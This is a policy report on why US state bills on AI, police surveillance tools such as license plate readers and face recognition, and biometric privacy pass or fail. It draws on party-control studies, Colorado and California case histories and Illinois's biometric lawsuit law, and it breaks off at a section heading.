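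The Idaho bill shows why it matters how a sponsor describes a problem. Its Republican sponsor first proposed that courts use only software shown to be free of bias. Opponents in the committee disputed that the software was racially biased, and a defense lawyer argued that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor then emphasized transparency, saying the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was unbiased, and the rest passed unanimously.

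The bail industry also supported the bill. Bail companies earn money when defendants have to pay for their release, so software that leads judges to release more people without payment threatens their income. The head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill and testified for it. Republicans could therefore support both the regulation and an established business.

Two Illinois proposals dealt with similar uses of AI in hiring but placed different requirements on employers. Representatives of both parties accepted the first, which required employers to tell applicants about the AI. Two years later, some Republicans opposed the second, which required employers to report applicants' race, although the bill included no penalties. Some saw the reporting requirement as an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

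The two Colorado bills had very different witnesses. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it, one from a security trade group and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A police chiefs' association favored a pause on new purchases until there were rules. The 2022 bill was arguably stricter, but it won more Republican votes.

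Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when a sponsor tries to attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. The sponsor of the license plate bill, for example, could present it as a limit on the police or as a limit on government databases. The thirty-day rule would be the same, but conservatives who dislike the first description might accept the second.

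This account fits the cases well, but four cases are too few to show which of the four influences mattered most. In Colorado, the witnesses, the industry and the subject all changed between 2021 and 2022. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, and they acknowledge that they could not observe party conflict causing bills to fail, which is the effect that matters most for explaining why technology bills fail.

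### Which states pass AI laws

Parinandi and colleagues used event-history analysis to study when states adopted AI laws. They made one record for each state in each year, starting in 2017. Each record included whether the state adopted its first AI law that year, along with its unemployment rate, party control and other conditions. States left the data after adopting their first law. From these records, they estimated which conditions made adoption more likely. A second version of the model kept states in the data after their first law so that later laws could be counted too.

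States with Democratic trifectas were more likely to adopt, but the evidence was weak. The result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if Democratic control had no relationship with adoption, chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. Researchers more often use a limit of one in twenty. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and the state's vote for Trump had no significant relationship with adoption. Neither did adoption by a neighboring state.

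The model also compared Democratic trifectas with all other states combined, so it could not show whether Democrats were unusually willing to pass AI laws or whether any party with full control would have passed more of them.

Unemployment and inflation were more clearly related to adoption, which was less likely when either was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared voters would see AI as a threat to jobs, but they did not test this explanation. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because unemployment was highest in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short and had less time for bills on any subject. The inflation result is even harder to interpret because the researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The six years of data therefore contain only six inflation rates, and many other things changed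 between those years. In the voting data, however, legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills when the economy was weak.

The sample was too small to settle these questions. The researchers tested about fifteen possible influences using 27 laws, and some states passed more than one law, so there were even fewer first adoptions. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten adoptions for each influence in such a model, which would allow two or three here. The lack of a significant result for the governor's party therefore does not show that it had no effect. In a 2025 podcast interview, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Parinandi called the study "already dated" and said that both parties were now active on AI.

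A newer study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), applies a different method to 386 bills from 2025. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that states with the same outcome share. The study rates each state on six conditions, including high income, a Democratic governor and an electorate that leans Democratic. A standard statistical model usually estimates the average effect of each condition separately, while this method can find, for example, that a Democratic governor matters only where voters lean Republican.

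Because few bills had passed or failed outright, the researchers mostly studied what kept bills from passing and what kept them from failing. Party appeared in several of the combinations they found:

- Bills tended not to pass in high-income states with Democratic-leaning voters.
- They also tended not to pass where a Democratic governor led a state with Republican-leaning voters, although this was the weakest of the four patterns for bills that had not passed.
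- Bills tended not to fail in states with Democratic governors.
- They also tended not to fail in Republican-leaning states that had been successful at reducing poverty.

Denford and colleagues mostly speculate about the reasons for these patterns. They suggest that technology companies persuade legislators in rich Democratic states to stall bills, but none of their six conditions measures lobbying. They also suggest that Republican legislators stall a Democratic governor's bills to deny the governor a victory. Checking that would require knowing who sponsored the bills and where in the process they stalled. The study measured how each state's voters lean, not which party controlled its legislature.

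The legislative calendar may explain part of the result. The data ends on October 20, 2025, and the researchers counted bills still pending as both "not passed" and "not failed." New York, New Jersey and California, which all had Democratic governors, let unfinished bills carry over into 2026, while Texas's had died in June. Bills could therefore appear less likely to fail under Democratic governors simply because several large Democratic states have two-year sessions.

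Six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 possible combinations, more than the number of states. Many combinations would describe one state or none, so a pattern could depend on a few unusual cases. The analysis is more useful for suggesting ideas to test than for predicting which bills will pass.

The 2026 results suggest that the two parties are about equally likely to pass some kind of AI law when they have full control of a state's government. Babwah Brennen found that 61% of states with Republican trifectas and 69% of those with Democratic trifectas had done so by July 1. Brookings' *In 2026 governor races local issues rival national trend* (2026) lists 23 Republican trifectas, 16 Democratic trifectas and 11 states with divided government. Since 29 states had enacted AI laws in total, these figures imply that about 4 of the 11 divided states had done so.

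| Party control | States | States with a new AI law by July 1, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| Democratic trifecta | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Divided | 11 | 4 | 36% |

The difference between the parties is very small. If one fewer Democratic state had passed a law, the Democratic share would have been 63%. The gap between trifectas and divided states is larger, which suggests that single-party control may matter more than which party has it. But that gap would have disappeared if three more divided states had passed a law. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, including California, where Babwah Brennen expected a law before the end of the year.

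Sponsorship did not become more bipartisan in the first half of 2026. About 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, the share fell from 11% to 7%. Three of the 260 bills introduced in 2025 were bipartisan, a much smaller share, but this doesn't establish that bipartisan bills are far more likely to pass. The two organizations that produced these figures may define a sponsor differently, and legislators sometimes add their names to a bill because it already looks likely to succeed.

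The parties did become more alike in the subjects they chose. In their report on 2025, Babwah Brennen and colleagues described "deepening partisanship," with Democratic states prioritizing privacy, taxes and antitrust, and Republican states prioritizing children's online safety, data centers and cryptocurrency. They expected the divide to grow in 2026, but by July Babwah Brennen found both parties passing laws on more of the same AI subjects, including companion chatbots.

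### Why party matters more for police reform

Party control is a much stronger predictor of police reform. In *The Politics of Police Reform in the States*, Sances (2025) examined 18 policies that states adopted after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Fourteen supported reform, such as limits on neck restraints, and four opposed it. Each state gained a point for every policy it adopted that supported reform and lost a point for every one that opposed it.

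States under Democratic control scored about 7 on average, divided states about 4 and Republican states about 1. Some of this difference reflects voters' views, since liberal states tend to elect Democrats. But Democratic states scored about 3.5 points higher than Republican ones after Sances accounted for the 2020 presidential vote, and 4.6 points higher after accounting for public opinion on police reform.

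Public support alone often wasn't enough to pass a law. Majorities in every state favored banning chokeholds, but only half the states limited neck restraints. In national surveys, 88% of Republicans wanted officers to wear body cameras, yet Republican-controlled states were 33 percentage points less likely than Democratic ones to require them.

Sances cautions that these results are descriptive and do not prove that party control caused the reforms. Democratic and Republican states differ in many other ways, and too few states switched party control during the period to compare the same state under both parties. The scores cover police accountability and the use of force, so they may not apply to license plate reader limits, which have drawn support from both parties.

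Part of the contrast with AI comes from how researchers measured the laws. Sances scored police laws by what they did, and party was important in explaining those scores. Nearly every state passed some kind of police law after 2020, so party would have seemed to make almost no difference if Sances had counted only whether a state passed one, as the trifecta figures do for AI.

The totals for AI laws also mix budget items with rules for companies. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 put specific duties on those who develop or use AI systems. Twelve states, a few of them Republican, passed those 33 laws. That is too few states to compare the parties reliably, but the party gap on AI regulation could be larger than the 61% and 69% suggest.

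## Why do limits on police surveillance usually fail?

Most bills to limit police surveillance fail, even though they often have sponsors from both parties. The usual explanation is opposition from police groups, which fits the best-documented cases. Governors have also stopped some of these bills, and civil liberties groups have helped defeat others that they considered too weak.

Bills on license plate readers show how common failure is. In 2025, legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills to regulate the readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted any, according to News From The States' *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025). In 2026, legislators in 35 states proposed nearly 100 bills by May. State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026) lists six states with new laws that year: Washington, Oregon,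 Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey. Indiana also passed a law, but it covers only homeowners' associations.

In both years, about one in five or six of the states with such bills passed one. The share of bills that passed in 2026 looks lower, at roughly 6 or 7%, compared with 12% to 18% in most counts of AI bills. This probably overstates the failure rate, because some were likely companion bills and the list may omit states that amended an older law.

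### How Colorado's plate reader bill failed

Colorado's Senate Bill 70 was quite similar to the license plate bill imagined earlier. Its main Senate sponsors were Judy Amabile, a Democrat from Boulder, and Lynda Zamora Wilson, a Republican from El Paso County. Colorado agencies can keep plate reader records for up to three years. The bill originally required police to get a warrant to search records more than 24 hours old, and to delete most records within days.

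*Bipartisan bill requiring warrants for license plate reader searches moves forward* (Denver7, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard about 70 witnesses over roughly five hours on February 23, 2026. A police sergeant from Aurora testified that license plate readers had helped solve the "vast majority" of his department's cases in the past year. News From The States reported that another witness described a case where he said police would have had too little information for a warrant, and the records would have been gone before they identified the suspect.

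When an officer testifies that surveillance helped solve a case, the bill's sponsor has a hard time answering. The officer knows the case, and legislators can't easily check whether another lead would have solved it.

The committee amended the bill to meet some of the objections. According to Vail Daily's *Bipartisan bill would limit Colorado law enforcement’s ability to access data*, the main amendments would let police search without a warrant for 72 hours instead of 24, keep most records for 30 days, and share them freely with other Colorado agencies. The committee then passed the bill 5–2, with one Democrat and one Republican opposed.

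Cost was the next obstacle. The first official estimate was $1,989,633 for the first year and $1,498,431 for the second, according to Complete Colorado's *License plate reader bill aimed at ICE clears Senate committee* (2026). Police can influence these estimates because legislative analysts ask affected agencies about the work a bill would create. The final estimate for SB 70, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-070* (2026), lists sheriffs, district attorneys and the state's public safety department among its contacts. But that estimate was zero because the analysts expected state agencies to absorb the work created by the amended bill, so cost can't explain the bill's final defeat.

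Police groups also lobbied legislators directly. Amabile told Boulder Reporting Lab that many colleagues had said they couldn't vote for the bill because they were "getting hammered by law enforcement." Some heard from their own police chiefs or city managers. The bill's formal opponents included associations of police chiefs, sheriffs, district attorneys and fire chiefs, along with several city governments. Legislators who ignored them risked a dispute with officials from their own districts.

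The February amendments also lost Amabile some progressive votes without winning enough moderate ones. A sponsor who changes a bill to win over one group can lose votes from the other.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, made the negotiations harder. His office said he would support putting "best practices" for plate readers into law, but that SB 70 went much further and would harm public safety. Amabile said Polis had threatened a veto if the warrant requirement stayed. In *Police Opposition Sinks Colo. Data Privacy Bills on Warrantless Access*, a Denver Post story, she said the threat left police groups no reason to negotiate, because they knew the governor would veto anything they disliked.

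On April 29, the sponsors asked the Senate to postpone the bill until July 4, after the end of the session. Amabile told The Colorado Sun (2026) that she would not reduce its protections to "mere window dressing" to get it passed. She also told Boulder Reporting Lab that she didn't have the votes. Both explanations may be true. The full Senate never voted on passage, so nobody knows how close the bill came.

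Zamora Wilson's second bill, SB 71, would have set rules for face recognition, drones and other police cameras. A week later, she asked the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee to postpone it indefinitely, and the members agreed 6–1, according to the committee's *Bill Summary For SB26-071* (2026).

### A bill that failed by one vote

Police can also get personal data by buying it from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information such as people's purchases and locations. Colorado's House Bill 1037 would have required police to get a warrant before buying this data. Its sponsors were Jennifer Bacon, one of the House's most progressive members, and Ken DeGraaf, one of its most conservative. Abortion rights groups, immigration groups and Rocky Mountain Gun Owners supported both this bill and SB 70.

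Police groups and the state's cities opposed HB 1037. The Colorado Municipal League's *HB26-1037* (2026) argued that the bill's definition of personal data was so broad that officials wouldn't know which everyday tools they could still use. The League also objected to the bill's private right of action.

After the first hearing, the sponsors rewrote the bill as a ballot question. The House Judiciary Committee rejected it 6–5 on April 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). Two Democrats and four Republicans voted no.

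One of the four, House Republican leader Jarvis Caldwell, was not a regular member of the committee and took Scott Slaugh's seat for the vote. Slaugh later said he had been undecided but leaned toward supporting the bill. Caldwell said Slaugh was uncomfortable voting because he had missed the first hearing, while Slaugh said Caldwell strongly opposed the bill and wanted to express that. If Slaugh had stayed and voted yes, the bill would have passed the committee, but it would still have needed to pass the Appropriations Committee and both chambers.

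Police opposition clearly mattered, since Slaugh described it as a reason for hesitating. But a substitution on the day of the vote decided the result, so a forecaster who knew every police group's position could still have predicted it wrongly.

### The argument over stored records

The Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police's main objection to the original version of SB 70 was that police often need plate records before they have enough evidence for a warrant. To get a warrant, an officer has to show probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An investigator with only a partial plate and a vague description of a car may not be able to show that, even though the records might identify the suspect.

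The chiefs also argued that police may not connect a series of burglaries or rapes until weeks after the first one, when the early records would be gone. They said limits on sharing would slow agencies pursuing car thieves across city and state lines. In their view, the emergency exception was too narrow because a stolen car linked to domestic violence might be dangerous before the threat was immediate. They added that anyone on the road can see a license plate, and that Colorado law already prohibited tracking lawful activity.

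The sponsors accepted that the cameras help solve crimes but were concerned about the database, because months of photographs of a car can show where its driver works, worships and sees a doctor. Yara Zokaie, a House sponsor, argued that reconstructing weeks of someone's movements is a search, for which the Constitution requires a warrant. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018.

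Supporters also pointed to misuse of plate readers. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that backed the bill, found at least 14 cases nationwide of officers using them to follow partners, former partners or strangers who interested them. It also reported that police in Loveland, Colorado, had shared their plate reader data with the US Border Patrol. The Loveland case weakens the Aurora sergeant's claim that the bill was unnecessary because state law already barred such sharing, though he was speaking about his own department.

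SB 70 would have left plate readers in place, and even the amended version would have let police search the data without a warrant for 72 hours. Legislators therefore needed to know how many cases depended on older records, and in how many of them police could have obtained a warrant. Neither side's best-known evidence quite answers those questions. Complete Colorado reported that plate reader data was involved in over 200 criminal cases in Thornton and led to over 300 arrests in Denver in 2025, but those totals don't show either number.

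The supporters had a similar problem with wrongful stops. In 2020, Aurora police stopped a family at gunpoint after a plate reader error, and the stop led to a $1.9 million settlement. A warrant rule for older records would do little to prevent a stop that begins with a live alert, though it would do more to keep an officer from searching months of records to follow a former partner.

### California's repeated failures

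California has regulated license plate readers since 2015, but attempts to strengthen the law have failed every year since 2022, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). The last two attempts, both by Democratic Senator Sabrina Cervantes, got the furthest.

Her 2025 bill, SB 274, would have required agencies to delete most records after 60 days and accept random state audits. The Senate passed an earlier version 26–10, and the Assembly passed the bill 41–29, according to the California Senate's *SB 274* (2025). The bill needed all 41 votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, writing that it "does not strike the delicate balance" between privacy and public safety and could impede criminal investigations.

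Cervantes tried again in 2026 with SB 1013, which originally set a 30-day limit. The Senate passed it 28–9, a wider margin than the year before, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013 (Cervantes)* (2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee also passed it.

Nearly 40 law enforcement agencies and police unions opposed SB 1013. They argued mainly that old plate data had helped solve cold cases and find missing people. The City of Irvine's *Notice of Opposition* (2026) objected to the bill's 30-day limit and its restrictions on sharing records with federal law enforcement.

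The amended bill would have archived records instead of deleting them, and police would have needed a warrant to search most of them after 60 days. This seemed to address both the cold-case argument and one of Newsom's reasons for the 2025 veto, but the California State Sheriffs' Association still opposed the bill. Its opposition is consistent with the Colorado chiefs' argument, since an archived record is of little use to an investigator who can't get a warrant for it.

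CalMatters' *SB 1013* (2026) shows that the Assembly voted 58–1 on August 27 to suspend a procedural rule for the bill. On the last day of the session, the Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, stopped the bill before it got a floor vote. CalMatters called the circumstances "mysterious." The last entry in the bill's official history is the rule suspension.

The 58–1 procedural vote doesn't prove that SB 1013 would have passed, because members often vote for a procedural motion without supporting the bill. The similar 2025 bill had no votes to spare, and CalMatters thought SB 1013 might have lost on the floor. The majority leader may have been protecting police interests, sparing colleagues a difficult vote, or avoiding another veto. The public record is consistent with all three.

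News accounts of the Colorado and California bills describe testimony, letters and calls from police groups. They don't give totals for lobbying spending or campaign donations, so they can't show whether money also mattered.

### Opposition from civil liberties groups

Civil liberties groups also oppose some of these bills. California's AB 1814, from 2024, would have barred police from making an arrest based only on a face recognition match. The ACLU of Northern California led more than 70 groups against it, and lawyers for people wrongly arrested after such matches testified against it. The bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee. *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024) describes it as the third bill in five years that would have approved government face recognition, and reports that all three failed.

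Their first objection was that the rule wouldn't work. An officer with a match can put the person's photograph in a lineup of similar faces, and a witness may choose it because the software picked someone who looks like the suspect. The officer then has a second reason for the arrest. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle write that almost all the known wrongful arrests happened in places that already had the same rule.

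They also argued that a weak law could be worse than none. It was unclear whether police use of face recognition was legal in California, and a law setting conditions for it would have made it clearly legal, whereas the ACLU wanted a ban.

The main argument against this strategy is that it left Californians with no new limit. An earlier state law banning face recognition on police body cameras expired in January 2023. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) calls California the exception to a national trend toward stronger limits.

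The disagreement depends on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones. Utah first limited police face recognition to serious crimes, then strengthened its law in 2024 by adding a warrant requirement. But strict laws don't always last. Virginia banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, then replaced the ban a year later with guidelines that allow broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*.

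California's SB 1186, in 2018, would have required each police agency to write a policy for every surveillance technology it used and get approval from local elected officials. Sheriffs were among the bill's opponents. They said the requirement conflicted with a state law that forbids county boards to obstruct their investigations. Lawmakers added a sentence saying that the bill would not limit that law, but the sheriffs still opposed it.

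Stop LAPD Spying, a Los Angeles group, opposed SB 1186 because it wanted a ban on the surveillance equipment, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2018), which supported the bill. The group argued that local officials routinely approve whatever the police request. The 40-member Senate passed the bill 21–15, with the minimum number of votes needed, but it died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file. A similar bill had died there the year before, after passing the Senate by the same vote.

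The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, blamed the police lobby and noted that the sponsor had already removed annual reports from the bill to reduce its cost. But *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology*, a student note in the California Law Review, says there is no clear indication of why the bill failed. With more than three dozen organizations in favor, one group's opposition probably mattered less than the sheriffs'. Civil liberties groups themselves led the opposition to AB 1814.

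This kind of split may become more common with license plate readers. *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026) calls the readers "an inherently dangerous infrastructure of mass surveillance." A group that wants to end the networks may find it harder to support a bill that keeps them but sets a deadline for deleting the data.

### Does police opposition explain the failures?

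In *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (2020), Mailyn Fidler and Lily Liu looked for obstacles shared by five cities where proposals for local control of police surveillance had failed or stalled: St. Louis, Hartford, Ann Arbor, Miami Beach and Northampton, Massachusetts.

In all five cities except Northampton, police objected from the start or council members wouldn't proceed without police support, and the proposal never reached the mayor. In July 2017, Miami Beach police sent the council a memo opposing the ordinance, which never appeared on the agenda again. Three of the five cities also had mayors with veto power who objected to the ordinance or favored more surveillance. Northampton's mayor vetoed its ordinance, saying it wasn't comprehensive enough, but Fidler and Liu suggest this may have been an excuse.

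These cases resemble SB 70 and SB 274, in which police groups and a governor raised similar objections. But they don't establish that police opposition caused the failures. Fourteen other localities passed such ordinances, and Fidler and Liu did not check whether police opposed those too. If police object to nearly every ordinance, their objections can't explain why some fail and others pass.

Opponents in all five cities called the ordinances unnecessary or a danger to public safety. Lawrence, Massachusetts, passed its ordinance despite the same kind of argument. The mayor said the council was solving a problem that did not exist, but the council overrode his veto in 2018.

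Fidler and Liu compared the failed and successful cities on only one obstacle, a focus on surveillance cameras. Debate centered on cameras in four of the five failed cases and in none of the successful ones. Residents often like cameras, so Fidler and Liu recommend ordinances that cover many kinds of surveillance. State bills don't follow this pattern very well. California's SB 1186 covered nearly every surveillance technology and still failed, while most laws that states have passed cover a single tool.

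A recent crime can also affect a bill's chances. Illinois House Bill 5521 would have banned police from using face recognition. It missed a committee deadline on March 27, 2026, the same day police arrested a man suspected of killing a university student. Police had used face recognition to identify the suspect. Capitol News Illinois' *Stalled surveillance bill highlights tension between privacy and public safety* reports that the bill's supporters decided not to pursue it further that session, partly because the debate had become tied to the killing. Police groups would have opposed the bill even without the killing.

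The evidence suggests that police opposition makes these bills less likely to pass, especially when the governor agrees with the police. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know the position of police groups on every such bill, including those that became law.

### What has passed

By late 2026, 28 states had a law that mentions plate readers, counting Indiana's rule for homeowners' associations. In February 2024, the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Use and Disclosure of Automated License Plate Recognition System Data* counted Kansas and at least 18 other states, and nine more have passed laws since.

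Some of these laws barely limit the police. The Kansas law only exempts license plate data from public records requests, which makes misuse harder for outsiders to discover. The Electronic Frontier Foundation declined to support bills in Arizona and Connecticut in 2026 because the bills would have blocked public access to this kind of information.

Fifteen states limited police use of face recognition by the end of 2024, up from twelve in 2022, according to Laperruque. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts thirteen states with laws on the technology. The totals differ partly because New Jersey's limit comes from a court ruling, not a statute.

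| State | Tool | Main limits on police |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2015 | Plate readers | A published use policy, with no deletion deadline for local police |
| Washington, 2020 | Face recognition | Notice to defendants, and no arrest based only on a match |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Face recognition | A court order |
| Maine, 2021 | Face recognition | Serious crimes only, with probable cause |
| Montana, 2023 | Face recognition | A warrant, serious crimes only, and notice to defendants |
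| Maryland, 2024 | Face recognition | Listed crimes only, and notice to defendants |
| Utah, 2024 | Face recognition | A warrant with exceptions, and serious crimes only |
| Idaho, 2025 | Plate readers | Police work and traffic analysis only, with training |
| Virginia, 2025 | Plate readers | Listed uses, and deletion after 21 days |
| Washington, 2026 | Plate readers | Listed uses, and deletion after 21 days |
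| Connecticut, 2026 | Plate readers | Deletion after 21 days, and no use for immigration enforcement |

Several states have passed warrant requirements for face recognition, but a warrant requirement for license plate searches was the main reason Polis threatened to veto SB 70. One likely reason for the difference is that police use the two tools at different points in an investigation. They typically use face recognition on a picture of someone committing a crime. Laperruque points out that the picture usually provides probable cause, so a warrant is easy to get. Plate searches often come earlier, when police are still looking for a suspect, so a warrant rule would prevent more of the searches they now make.

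Florida's 2013 drone law generally requires a warrant before police use a drone to gather evidence. It may have passed because few police departments had drones then, so they had few solved cases to describe to legislators. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, enacted in 2015, generally requires a warrant for private messages and phone location records. Police asking for those records often already know whose phone or account they want, which may have helped the law pass.

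The 21-day deletion deadlines in Virginia, Washington and Connecticut are stricter than the 30 days in the amended SB 70 or the 60 days in the bill Newsom vetoed. A bill with a short deadline can therefore pass, but whether it becomes law may depend on the governor. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin asked legislators to change 21 days to 30. The House refused, 47–46, and he signed the bill anyway, according to Land Line's *More states adopt rules on license plate readers* (2025).

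Some of the new laws also offered the police something in return. Virginia's law would let the State Police put license plate readers along state highways if legislators approved the provision again in 2026. Washington's law allows searches for felonies, gross misdemeanors, stolen cars and missing people, among other purposes. Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that critics found the list too broad and the 21-day retention period too long. It's unclear whether police groups in these states accepted the limits or failed to stop them.

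Rules that require agencies to publish a policy may be the easiest to pass, but they can be weak without enforcement. California's 2015 plate reader law included such a rule, and so did a companion measure on devices that intercept phone signals. In early 2016, EFF and volunteers found 69 cities and counties that were probably using plate reader data without posting a policy, according to the California Law Review note. CalMatters has since reported that police in Southern California repeatedly shared plate data with federal immigration agencies, which the 2015 law forbids.

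Cities and state agencies can also restrict plate readers without a new law. More than 200 cities and police agencies ended plate reader contracts in August 2026, according to a count by the privacy group Secure Justice that CalMatters cites. Florida reportedly ordered the cameras off its state highways at about the same time (DeFlock The USA, *Florida Orders ALPR Cameras Off State Highways*, 2026). But ending a contract with one company doesn't always remove the cameras. In March, Denver's city council approved a contract with another company to replace the city's provider, Flock.

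## Why did some privacy laws spread and biometric lawsuits not?

Companies are the main opponents of bills that limit what they can do with personal data, just as police groups are the main opponents of limits on police surveillance. But companies have often been willing to accept a privacy law, or even write one, as long as individuals can't sue under it.

By June 2026, 24 states had a general consumer privacy law, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog. Almost all of those laws leave enforcement to the state, but the Illinois biometric law of 2008 lets individuals sue. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) describes it as the only biometric privacy law in the country that does.

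### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. It applies to companies and other private organizations but not to government agencies.

If a gym in Illinois uses members' fingerprints to unlock its door, it must tell each member in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get the member's written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the prints. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the gym must delete a print once it has no further use for it, or within three years of the member's last contact with the gym, whichever comes first.

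Following these rules is fairly cheap. An employer can even make consent a condition of the job, so a signed form and a published policy would prevent most lawsuits over fingerprint time clocks. Violations can be very expensive because anyone "aggrieved by a violation" can sue and recover money for each one, according to Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes § 20*. According to Recording Law, a person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus attorneys' fees. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

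### How the damages add up

A hypothetical employer has 100 workers who scan a finger when they arrive and when they leave, and it never asked for their written consent. Over 250 working days, each worker makes 500 scans, for a total of 50,000.

In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan without consent was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court noted that judges could award less than the maximum and suggested that legislators review the law.

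They did so in 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person in the same way commits only one violation. For the employer with 100 workers, the maximum for a year of scans changed as follows:

| Type of violation | Counting each scan | Counting each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Intentional or reckless ($5,000) | $250 million | $500,000 |

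The amendment reduced the total by a factor of 500 in this example, but it helps much less when a company has many customers. An app that scanned the faces of a million Illinois residents without consent could still owe $1 billion, at $1,000 per person. Facebook had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature, and that case didn't depend on counting each scan separately.

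### Why other states didn't copy it

The Illinois bill passed unanimously in 2008. Stores in the state had been testing fingerprint payments, and one of the main companies behind them, Pay By Touch, had just gone bankrupt. Legislators worried about what would happen to its customers' fingerprints. Few other companies used biometrics at the time, so few had a reason to fight the bill. It also exempted many financial institutions and government contractors, which may have kept them from opposing it.

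The major lawsuits began around 2015. After that, any company with a fingerprint time clock or a face recognition feature could see how much a similar law might cost it. The Illinois law, like Florida's 2013 drone law, probably benefited from coming early.

Texas and Washington passed biometric laws before most of the large Illinois settlements, but neither law lets individuals sue. The Texas law, from 2009, requires notice and consent and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If each of the 100 workers counted as one violation, the employer could owe $2.5 million, far more than in Illinois today. But only the attorney general can bring the case, and a state office is unlikely to notice one employer's time clock. Texas didn't bring its first case until 2022, when it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

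Washington's 2017 law also relies on the attorney general for enforcement. It excludes data generated from photographs and videos, so it doesn't cover many uses of face recognition.

Legislators in New York, Maryland and several other states have since introduced biometric bills with a right to sue like the one in Illinois. No reliable count of these bills seems to exist, partly because a bill can copy the lawsuit provision without the rest of the text. No other state had passed a law like Illinois's by 2026, although New York City and Portland, Oregon, have narrower local rules that let individuals sue.

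Business groups have also struggled to change the Illinois law. *HB5374* and, in a later session, *HB2252* and *HB4686* would have based damages on a person's actual losses, but all three failed. Under the later two, someone who lost $200 because of a reckless violation could have recovered at most $400, and someone who lost nothing would have received nothing. A legislature that passes few controversial bills leaves existing law in place, which helps businesses in New York and hurts them in Illinois.

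### California's deal and Washington's failed bill

California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2018 because voters might otherwise have passed a stricter one. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law by the late June deadline. The ballot measure would have let people sue over a wide range of violations and would have been hard for legislators to amend. The compromise let people sue only over certain data breaches, and it passed unanimously.

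Privacy supporters had threatened a ballot measure, so if companies had killed the bill in committee, the stricter version would have gone to the voters instead of the existing law staying in place. Privacy supporters in many states couldn't make the same threat because those states have no process for citizens to put a law on the ballot.

Most other states adapted the text of a Washington bill that never passed. The bill, the Washington Privacy Act of 2019, borrowed ideas from European privacy law. *Laboratories of Capture*, a report critical of industry lobbying that Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland wrote for the reform group Issue One, traces the bill's history. Microsoft's president called legislators to ask for their support, and one of its policy directors marked up the final draft. The company's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019.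 Amazon's rose more than sixfold, to $2.3 million. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying in Washington, so they don't show how much went to the privacy bill.

The bill died that April and failed again in later years, despite the backing of two of the state's largest companies. In 2020, both chambers passed versions but couldn't agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. Local privacy groups also fought the bill because they thought it was too weak.

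Virginia passed a law with a similar structure in 2021. Residents can get a copy of their data from a company, have it corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale or use for targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* still refers to the structure that most state privacy laws share as the Washington Privacy Act framework, even though Washington never enacted that act.

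### How companies promoted the Virginia text

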